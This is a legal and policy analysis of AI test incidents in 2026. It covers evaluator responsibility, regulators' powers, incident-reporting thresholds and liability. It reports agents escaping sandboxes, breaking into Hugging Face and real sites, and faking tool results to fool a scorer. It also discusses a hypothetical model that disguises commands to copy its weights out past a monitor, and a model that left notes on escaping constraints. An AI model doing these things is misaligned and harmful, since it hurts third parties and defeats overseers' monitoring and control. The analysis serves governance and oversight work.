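Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that companies need one standard for all 50 states because conflicting rules are expensive, especially for small businesses. His examples on the same panel were age-verification laws. The argument is weaker for frontier testing, because the three state laws are very similar and exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties.

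On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change Section 9(b) to "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would remain in force. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Those requirements could cover some internal use before release, but Trahan has not published the full text and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

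A federal floor would protect most of what the states have done, but it can be hard to tell whether a state law is stricter than a federal one. New York, for instance, requires a more detailed safety framework than California does. If a federal law required less detail than New York's but added an audit, a court would have to decide whether New York's law was stricter as a whole or only on one point.

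Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passes. At the panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

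## Finding who is responsible for a test environment

No EU or US statute expressly makes anyone responsible for keeping a test environment closed. A test may involve a developer that supplies the model, an evaluator that designs the task, a firm that hosts the computers and a public body that asks questions afterwards. The developer has most of the legal duties. The evaluator and the host answer mainly to the developer, under contracts that outsiders have not seen. This division of responsibility became important in 2026 because one evaluator, the Israeli start-up Irregular, ran tests in which models from four developers reached the open internet.

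### What each party owes

A developer keeps its legal duties when it hires a contractor. A company with a systemic-risk model on the EU market must manage that model's risks wherever the test takes place. Under US state law, a large developer must also keep any promise in its published framework about checking outside assessors. Most other statements about sandboxes, such as OpenAI's plans for better isolation and logging, are promises that no regulator approves.

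The US state laws barely apply to evaluators. The EU AI Act might cover an evaluator as a "deployer", defined as anyone who uses an AI system under its own authority. An evaluator that connects a model to its own tools and runs it fits that definition quite well. But the Act excludes most testing of unreleased models, and it covers a deployer outside the EU only if someone uses the system's output in the EU. Most of a deployer's duties also concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, not hacking tests.

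The host of a test environment may be a cloud company that knows nothing about the test. Cloud contracts commonly make the company responsible for the machines and the customer responsible for configuring them. The company may therefore have no duty to notice that a supposedly isolated test has an internet connection.

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had supplied the models, run the test and hosted it, so nobody disputed whose environment had failed. In Irregular's tests, the developers supplied the models, while Irregular designed the task and hosted the environment.

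A contract could settle much of what the statutes leave open, such as who decides whether a test has internet access, who monitors the logs, who may stop a run, and who warns a third party whose server an agent has entered. Irregular's agreements apparently did not settle these questions well enough. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. It also wants companies to agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident.

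### Irregular and its tests

Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher at IBM, and Omer Nevo, who had worked at Google, founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs. The company is based in Tel Aviv, has raised about $80 million and was valued at $450 million in 2025, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays a CNBC report. CNBC reported a staff of about 35, while The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* reports roughly 45. In a typical test, Irregular tells a model that it is in a safe environment and should do whatever is necessary to reach its goal.

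The test that went wrong measured whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company steal data from a production database. The model had to explore the company's network, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular's engineers invented a company name and gave it to the model along with the addresses of the simulated target inside Irregular's own network.

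Irregular normally checks that an invented name does not belong to anyone, but this time it missed a little-known real domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few, models attacked the real site. They exploited its weaknesses, extracted credentials and got into a production database. One model ended up on another site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials.

Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That is consistent with Anthropic's count of six runs in 141,006. Irregular argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model, since the real site lacked common protections and most frontier models could have broken in. That is fair as far as hacking skill goes, but it also means that only a network setting in Tel Aviv protected the site's owner.

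### Who left the internet on

Accounts of the error differ in ways that would matter in a contract dispute. Anthropic called it a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggests that both sides contributed. OpenAI, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), blamed a "testing-environment misconfiguration" in evaluations that were meant to be isolated, which places the fault with the host. Irregular wrote that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but it also defended controlled access as sometimes critical to a realistic test.

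Lahav was more direct on 3 November, when he told Bloomberg that nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. If that is right, the immediate mistake was Irregular's. But the developers could have done something too. Anthropic found its incidents in its own records, so it could have found the earliest one months sooner.

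The search also led to the other developers being told. According to CNBC, Anthropic notified Irregular within days of starting its review, and Irregular found that the fault affected other customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in late July. Anthropic disclosed its case publicly on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta in the same week. Google did not disclose its case until September, about seven weeks after Anthropic.

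On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether any other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). If Constantin's dates are correct, Irregular already knew about Google. It has since said that it withheld its own account until all the relevant customers had commented, "out of respect for their respective processes". A contractor that spoke before its clients would probably upset them, which is a reason not to rely on contractors to inform the public.

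Irregular's account has gaps. Irregular describes two outside targets, while Anthropic reported three organisations. It says the affected parties were notified, but not when or by whom. A critic quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, complained that the post named nobody responsible for the fixes and that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Irregular has promised a white paper on good practice but has not given a publication date.

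### Depending on a few evaluators

Sundeep Bhimireddy, who heads AI at the start-up Von, told CNBC that developers want outside testers because they do not want to mark their own work. He named only METR and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, as having expertise similar to Irregular's. When so few firms can do the work, an unsuitable name and an open connection at one of them can affect several developers at once.

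Shared contractors also pass warnings between companies. Anthropic's discovery led Irregular to warn three competitors that had not announced any problem, and Meta has confirmed that it learned of its case this way. If each company had built its own version of the test, some might still not know about their cases. Running tests in-house is not obviously safer either, since OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

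The small market leaves customers little choice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they will continue to work with Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. METR was also receiving requests for even more independent reviews after the summer's incidents, according to a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and security.

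Tight deadlines make mistakes more likely. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours before a release to run thousands of simulations on several models, and its staff cannot read all the logs by hand. Ordinary monitoring software doesn't help much, because in a hacking test it flags nearly everything the model is supposed to do. Only the developer sets the release date, so it may have to give its evaluator more time if it wants a better-checked environment.

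### What public bodies can do

The table compares the bodies most likely to ask about a test. The staff and budget figures for the AI Office, the UK institute and Australia's institute are from 2025, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Body | Legal basis | Demand information | Enter premises or test models | Stop a test | Staff and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 75a | Yes, backed by fines | Can test marketed models; can inspect premises in the EU for some AI systems | No express power; can require risk reduction or take a model off the market | More than 125 staff |
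| California Office of Emergency Services (OES) | SB 53 | Receives reports but cannot compel answers | No | No | One AI adviser; $3 billion and 1,914 posts for the whole office in 2026–27 |
| New York Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Receives filings and can add to them by rule | None in the act | No | Charges on large developers; staff — |
| CAISI (US) | Agreements with developers | No | Tests by agreement | No | — |
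| AISI (UK) | No statute of its own | No | Tests by agreement | Only its own | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | No statute of its own | No | Tests by agreement | No | A$29.9 million to set it up |

Of these six, only the EU AI Office has statutory powers to test models or enter premises. Those powers depend on whether the model or system is on the market, so they are weakest during the tests that most need supervision.

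### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can ask a provider for its technical documents and any other information needed to check compliance, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand (Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024)). Providers that do not answer, or that give misleading answers, face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

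Article 92 lets the Office, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate a model if the answers are not enough or to investigate systemic risk. The provider must give access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* describes draft procedural rules that would extend this access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. Hosting infrastructure might include the computers used for a test, but rules made under Article 92 cannot require more access than the article allows.

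Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned recall as a possibility "in extreme cases". A recall would not stop tests of a model that is not on the market. A demand to reduce risk could affect tests of a marketed model, for example by requiring its developer to isolate it properly before running more tests.

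The Office used its powers for the first time in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably better because his firm represents providers. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. The Commission has not named the recipients of another set of requests, on safety and security, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models.

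In its safety requests, the Office asked developers about independent external evaluations, which is the closest any regulator has come to asking them about companies like Irregular. A developer's answer could show which evaluators it uses and how it checks them, and the Office could also request the contract if needed to judge compliance. The Office can therefore learn about an evaluator in Tel Aviv without having any power over that company.

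The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, nobody has to answer a simple request, although any answer must be correct. For models, however, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes fines for providers that fail to respond to a request under Article 91, so a provider would be unwise to assume from the title that it can ignore the questions.

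Since July, the Office has also been able to enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* gives the full list of powers, which includes ordering a company to keep its data. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge can check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive but cannot question whether it is necessary.

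This power applies to AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). OpenAI's coding agent would qualify if it runs on an OpenAI model. An agent that an evaluator assembles by connecting its own tools to another company's model probably would not, because different companies provide the system and the model. A national authority would have to handle that case, if the Act applied at all. Officials also cannot use the power outside the Union, so they could not visit Irregular's offices or a Californian data centre.

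### California, New York and CAISI

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) mainly handles disasters. Its cybersecurity centre runs the portal for developers' reports under SB 53, which the public can also use to report incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Of the office's $3 billion budget, $2.4 billion is for grants and disaster funding, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). Transformer reports that a single AI Science Advisor reviews the risk summaries and can do little about a bad one except alert the attorney general.

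Starting in 2027, OES will report on the incidents it receives, but CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies shared with legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed. A developer could therefore describe a dangerous test environment to the state and get no further response.

New York's Department of Financial Services has more potential because it supervises banks and insurers and has long examined companies' records and internal controls. The RAISE Act lets it write rules on reporting but does not let it examine a developer as it examines a bank. Its first important choice will be whether to hire people who can judge a containment plan or simply to file the reports developers send.

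CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a part of the Commerce Department that does not regulate companies. CAISI's testers might learn about weak containment while working with a developer, but they could not order the developer to fix it.

### When the government runs the test

The UK's AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models and advises ministers about the models' risks. In the July test that went wrong, AISI chose the tasks and the network access, so it had the role that Irregular and the developers shared in their own tests. No AI regulator had authority over it.

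This creates a conflict of interest. Ministers who wanted to know whether AISI had tested safely would naturally ask the government's experts on AI testing, who work at AISI. AISI also needs developers to keep lending it models, because it has no power to demand them. AISI might be reluctant to publish something that embarrassed a company or made its own test environment look unsafe.

AISI responded to the July incident with a detailed, self-critical report within a week, which counts somewhat against this worry. But Irregular's account is much less precise, and AISI decided how to investigate itself and what to publish. It might have been less open about a more embarrassing incident.

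The EU AI Office could face a similar conflict, because it enforces the rules and Article 92 lets it run its own evaluations. If an agent escaped during one of these evaluations, the Commission would be investigating itself. Using outside experts would help only if they were independent of the test's designers. Executive Order 14409 raises the same problem in the United States, where the government's classified tests are even harder for outsiders to check.

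### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK has no statute on frontier models. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no such bill. A week later, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, though its call does not bind the government.

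A single regulator would not automatically solve the problem with AISI. If ministers turned AISI into the regulator, the same organisation would set the rules for tests and run them. A separate body would need staff who understood agent testing, and AISI already employs many of the people in Britain who do. The bill would also have to say whether it covered government tests. For now, a company that tests an unreleased model in London must obey general law on hacking, data protection and contracts, but does not need permission to start.

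Australia has taken a similar position. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws, although the government had earlier proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The government set aside A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute, less than half of AISI's yearly budget. If an agent under test in California broke into a server in Sydney, the institute could offer expertise but could not order the developer to hand over its logs.

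### Whether anyone licenses or inspects test environments

No public body in the EU, the United States, the UK or Australia licenses or routinely inspects the environments in which developers run hacking tests like those of July 2026 on frontier models. Some authorities can, however, inspect other kinds of AI test, or parts of the infrastructure that a frontier test uses.

The clearest exception is in the EU AI Act's rules for testing high-risk systems on people in real-world conditions. Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions* says the company must submit its plan to the national market surveillance authority. The authority must approve the test, although silence for 30 days generally counts as approval. It can make unannounced inspections, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 76* makes it responsible for ensuring that the test follows the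 Act. This approval process is close to a licence, but it does not cover laboratory tests of a general-purpose model's hacking ability.

California's new law on independent verification organisations, listed in LegiScan's *CA SB813*, does not yet provide for inspecting the environments where tests take place.

### Cyber agencies and data protection authorities

Most national cyber agencies lack the powers to supervise test environments, though they seem suited to the role because containing an AI agent resembles keeping out an attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives advice and helps with incidents but does not regulate companies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies but not to AI developers.

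The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, goes further by letting national authorities inspect large cloud companies, including through random checks, and order them to fix weaknesses. If a cloud company in the Union hosts a test, an authority could therefore examine the computers involved. It would mainly check whether outsiders can break into the host, but in July the danger came from a customer's agent breaking out. An inspector could approve the building and its network even if the customer's sandbox was open to the internet.

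Data protection authorities have stronger powers over the companies themselves. In the EU they can demand information, enter premises and ban the processing of personal data. The AI Act leaves these powers in place even for the tests it excludes (according to the copy kept by ETO, a technology research group). In 2023 Italy's authority used its powers on a released product, ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about a month.

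Data protection laws apply only where personal data is involved, and their territorial limits are again a difficulty. An authority could easily ask Hugging Face whether it had protected its European customers' data, but it might struggle to show that EU data protection law covered OpenAI's test, which ran on OpenAI's own computers and had no intended connection with Europe. Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in, would then face more questions than OpenAI, which caused it.

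In Britain, the data protection regulator is also the only body in this section with formal powers over AISI. It can demand information from government departments and inspect how they handle personal data. AISI's agent researched the maintainers of a software project and sent messages to real people, so the regulator could probably ask how the institute had protected these people. It could rule on whether the agent should have had internet access only if that access affected somebody's data.

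## Deciding whether a test incident must be reported and who is liable

In the United States and the EU, whether an incident must be reported depends mainly on how much harm it causes, and the tests that went wrong in 2026 caused little measurable harm. The organisation that ran a test may still owe compensation to the people it affected, but criminal law is poorly suited to an attack that no human intended.

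### What the states count as an incident

The California Legislature, in *California SB 53* (2025), defined a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
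- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same four events. The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 also uses them.

Only the clause on deception applies when nobody has been harmed. It exempts deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a developer that tests whether a model will tamper with its monitoring has nothing to report if the model does so. But if a model tampers with its monitoring during an ordinary hacking test, the exception should not apply, because nobody designed the test to produce that behaviour. "Designed" refers to what the testers were trying to find out, so a developer would have a weak argument if it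 replied that any hacking test without safeguards invites tampering.

The harm conditions were late additions to SB 53. A California Legislature analysis lists, among the amendments, a change that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes the words "death or bodily injury" to the final amendments. New York made a similar change. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original act required a report of any event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. The attack on Hugging Face would have fit that example well.

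California kept a slightly wider definition in its Labor Code, where the theft of a model's weights counts even if it damages only property. That definition helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection, but developers don't have to report under it. A court would probably infer that the legislature deliberately left property damage out of the reporting rule.

The reporting rules do cover unreleased models, because a report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

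### How quickly a developer must report

| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Determination that an incident occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
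| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

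In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This duty covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. A company in California could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition. New York and Illinois prevent that argument by starting the period when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

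Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and smaller developers are exempt from them.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If an agency tested a model under a contract that required secrecy, the developer might not have to tell California about an escape.

Hugging Face could have filed a report itself through California's portal. The state must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

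### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49), which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
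- serious harm to property or the environment.

These thresholds are much lower than California's billion dollars, but the definition still requires harm. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes an incident, in which harm occurs, from an "AI hazard", in which it could occur. Freshfields points out that the draft concerns only the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the reporting rule for high-risk systems. That rule applies only to systems on the EU market. Developers of models with systemic risk have a separate reporting duty under Article 55.

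That separate duty could include harm done during testing. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 115*, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) likewise requires signatories to track serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Neither text brings an unmarketed model under the Act, so the duty would mainly cover new versions and tests of a model already on the market.

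The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. A reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible is enough to require a report. The signatory must then update its report at least every four weeks and send a final one, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

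Lawyers may worry that reporting an incident promptly will be used against their client. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm is unsure whether this will hold in practice.

### The Hugging Face attack under state law

SB 53 was the only state law in force in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July. That was five days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. The three laws use the same definition, so the result would have been the same under any of them. The analysis below assumes that both models exceeded the computing threshold.

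**Access to weights.** The agents copied private code and collected credentials, but no published account describes anyone taking OpenAI's weights. Nobody died or was injured either, so this clause doesn't apply.

**Loss of control.** OpenAI had much less control over its agents than it intended, but without an injury, it doesn't matter whether that amounted to a loss of control.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the definition of catastrophic risk covers. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage, and the cost of investigating the breach and replacing credentials was surely far below $1 billion.

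Smaller harm probably does not fall under the clause, which refers to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of mass casualties or enormous losses, and it is hard to see how one could materialise without them. Because SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally, a regulator could still argue that the risk of an autonomous cyberattack materialised at Hugging Face, and that the law sets no minimum for the harm that followed.

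**Deception of the developer.** This is the clause most likely to apply, and each part of it needs checking:

| Part of the clause | Evidence from the Hugging Face case | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques | About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results | Probably |
| Against its developer | The scorer that the agents hoped to fool was OpenAI's | Yes |
| To subvert controls or monitoring | The agents thought the scorer read their transcripts for cheating, but it did not | Arguable |
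| Outside a test designed to elicit this | ExploitGym measures hacking, not deception | Yes |
| In a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | The faked results were small experiments, but agents were attacking another company at the time | Doubtful |

The last part probably decides the matter. The faked tool results look too minor to report on their own, but the case for a report is much stronger if a regulator considers everything the agents did, including the cooperation of about 700 of them in a break-in. The statute doesn't specify which approach to take or what level of risk to compare with.

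The agents got around OpenAI's controls when they broke out of the sandbox, but they did so by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception. Using stolen logins is closer to deception, but the victim was Hugging Face, and the clause covers only deception of the developer.

Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, concluded in July that the attack "(seemingly) wouldn't qualify" under any of the three state laws, as quoted by Transformer. California later reached the same conclusion about SB 53, Pho reported on 9 September. Arnold wrote before the outside investigators published their findings on faked tool results, which are the best evidence that the attack must be reported. His conclusion is still probably right, but less certain than it was in July, and no court has considered the question.

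If the deception clause did apply and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report to California was due by 4 August. A New York-style deadline would have expired on 23 July.

### The same attack under EU rules

Of the two models in the attack, the EU rules could apply only to GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming it was on sale in the EU. Only a small number of Sol's agents took part, but the attack may still have to be reported because the definition includes indirect causes.

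Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health. Hugging Face cut the agents off within about two days, so a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also seems ruled out. Serious harm to property is arguable, depending on whether copying code and credentials harms property or only the owner's interests. The incident might also have breached fundamental-rights obligations if the five customer datasets contained personal data and EU data protection law applied to OpenAI's test.

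The Code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including cyberattacks, within five days. But its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a developer could argue that this deadline applies only to breaches that already qualify as serious incidents under the Act. A regulator could answer that a serious breach of another company's systems will nearly always harm property or people's data rights.

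The regulator has the better argument, and a cautious signatory would have reported by 25 July. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. The Code does not require signatories to publish incident reports, so the lack of a public report does not show whether OpenAI filed one.

### A milder incident that must be reported

Suppose that in March 2027 engineers at a large developer in San Francisco use an unreleased frontier model to write code, and a monitoring program screens its commands. One night the model disguises a series of commands as routine backups and copies part of its own weights to an outside server. An engineer finds the copy the next morning and deletes it. Nobody has been hurt, and no other company has lost anything.

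This is a critical safety incident because the model deceived its developer to defeat monitoring outside a test. Copying weights to a server outside the company also brings the model closer to escaping its developer's control, which is one of the dangers in the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer must report the incident to California within 15 days, and to the New York office within 72 hours if the model also runs partly in New York.

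If a red team had instructed the model to try to smuggle out its weights, the exception for evaluations would apply, and the developer would not have to report anything. The exception would apply even if the weights had reached a public server by mistake, because it does not depend on whether the test stayed contained.

The overnight copying did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face and affected no outsiders, but it is the clearer case for a report. The deception clause is about a model deceiving its own developer, so it is badly suited to tests that harm outsiders or are run by someone else. If a model deceived the monitoring at Irregular or AISI during a test, the clause would not apply on a literal reading, because the model would not have deceived "the frontier developer".

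A real case may lie in between. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. Whether OpenAI should have reported this to California would depend on whether the model had hidden the notes from its monitors and how useful they were.

### Whether the threshold is too high

Developers deliberately look for bad behaviour, and a good test programme finds a lot of it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents while its staff used Mythos Preview. If developers had to report every such incident within 72 hours, California's single AI adviser could not read all the reports and might miss the most serious ones. Developers might also look less carefully, since a company cannot have a duty to report what it has not found.

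These are good reasons for not requiring a report of every worrying test result, but they are less convincing for incidents in which a model acts against an outsider, since such incidents are rare and whether they cause harm depends partly on luck. AISI's agent would have behaved the same way if the software maintainer had accepted its malicious code. The law would have treated the two outcomes differently, although a regulator could learn as much from either.

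Arnold complained that "almost nothing qualifies" for a report. Under this definition, California's yearly incident reports may contain hardly anything. The EU does a little better because a serious incident report must include any related pattern of near misses, which the Code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. But developers send this information only after a serious incident, and it comes from monitoring that starts when a model goes on the market, so it leaves out near misses in earlier tests.

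Developers voluntarily disclosed some test incidents in 2026, but slowly. According to Transformer, OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that its long-running model had escaped a sandbox and posted results on GitHub. A rule requiring developers to report near misses would have to distinguish escapes like that one from ordinary test results.

### Criminal law and intent

Laws against hacking apply to anyone, whether or not a model is on the market, but most require intent. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. California's equivalent requires the person to act knowingly. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. EU law directs member states to punish intentional attacks.

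A model cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to charge a person who had the necessary intent, or a company responsible for that person's acts. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack practice targets. The agents' written reasoning identified their actions as breaking the rules, but no court has treated a model's reasoning as its developer's criminal intent, and doing so would be a radical step.

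The prosecution's best argument would be about what the staff knew. Under US law, a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact they believe is highly probable may count as knowing it. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after taking down a service that agents had taken over. But its staff had reported the flaw to the service's maker, which suggests carelessness rather than deliberate avoidance, and carelessness is not enough for the offence.

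Irregular came closer to directing an attack on a real company, because its engineers gave the models a target name that turned out to belong to one. But the engineers believed the target was imaginary, so they did not intend to break into a real site.

AISI's researchers deliberately gave their agents internet access, but that does not mean they intended the agents to break the law online. Intent would be much easier to prove if testers learned that an agent was inside a stranger's server and let it continue to see what it would do. Testers should therefore have a rule to stop the test as soon as they learn of such a break-in, and should record who stopped it and when.

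### Negligence and the autonomy defence

A victim can win a negligence claim without proving intent, but must show that the tester owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused damage that the law compensates.

After the warnings it had in May, June and early July, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Anthropic and Irregular's other customers could more plausibly argue that they had relied on a specialist, though Anthropic had the records that eventually revealed the problem.

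Damage would be the harder issue for a victim. US courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss when there is no injury, property damage or special relationship between the parties. In 2019, for example, the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly staff time, investigation costs and lost trust. The company would have to persuade a court that breaking into its servers damaged its property, or bring a different type of claim.

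California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not distinguish between released and unreleased models, so it should apply to harm caused during a test. Because it covers users of AI, it could apply to an evaluator such as Irregular as well as to the developer.

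The rule does not make a developer automatically liable, because the victim must still prove negligence and damage. The defendant can also argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else shared the blame. OpenAI could point to the Hugging Face customers who left their credentials exposed online, and Irregular could point to the poor security of the site that the models entered.

New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. A developer might try to describe the model's own unexpected behaviour as such a factor. The clause only prevents RAISE from removing that argument, and a New York court could still reject it under ordinary negligence law.

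RAISE and SB 315 also expressly rule out private lawsuits for breaches of their provisions, so the victim of an escaped test can't sue the developer for failing to file a report. The state laws leave other legal duties intact, however, and the victim might use the developer's published safety framework as evidence of what reasonable care required.

A victim who sues under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would avoid some of the arguments about financial loss, since the act lets victims recover the cost of responding to a break-in. But the victim must prove the same intent that a prosecutor would have to prove, although to a lower standard, and the act excludes claims for negligent software design.

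Product liability law is unlikely to help those harmed by a test incident. The EU's new directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software without proof of fault. But only individuals can claim, and a model that exists only for testing is not a product on the market.

### Contracts and data breaches

Contract law may give some victims a better claim than negligence. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and online services normally forbid customers from accessing other people's accounts or probing the service for weaknesses. A company can breach these terms without intending to. Whether OpenAI breached its contract would depend on the wording and on whether a court treated the agents' acts as the company's own. The terms might also limit the damages. The organisations whose systems Irregular's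 test models entered may have had no contract with anyone involved.

Developers and evaluators can decide in their contract which of them pays a victim. The victim can still sue either one, but the contract affects which company has a financial reason to check the network settings.

Data-breach laws put most of their duties on the organisation that was breached. Under EU data protection law, an organisation responsible for personal data must notify its national authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. California requires businesses to tell affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. The EU's NIS2 directive requires important digital companies to send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

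If OpenAI's agents exposed personal data, these laws would have placed the duty to notify the authorities mainly on Hugging Face. It would have had to do so within days, when it did not know that the attack was part of a test. OpenAI had no equivalent duty as the attacker, although a European authority could argue that it became responsible for any personal data its agents collected.

### Charges, suits and settlements

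As of early December, no criminal charge, lawsuit or settlement over the 2026 incidents appears to be public, although Hugging Face had informed law enforcement by 16 July and the FTC's wider inquiry into AI companies continues.

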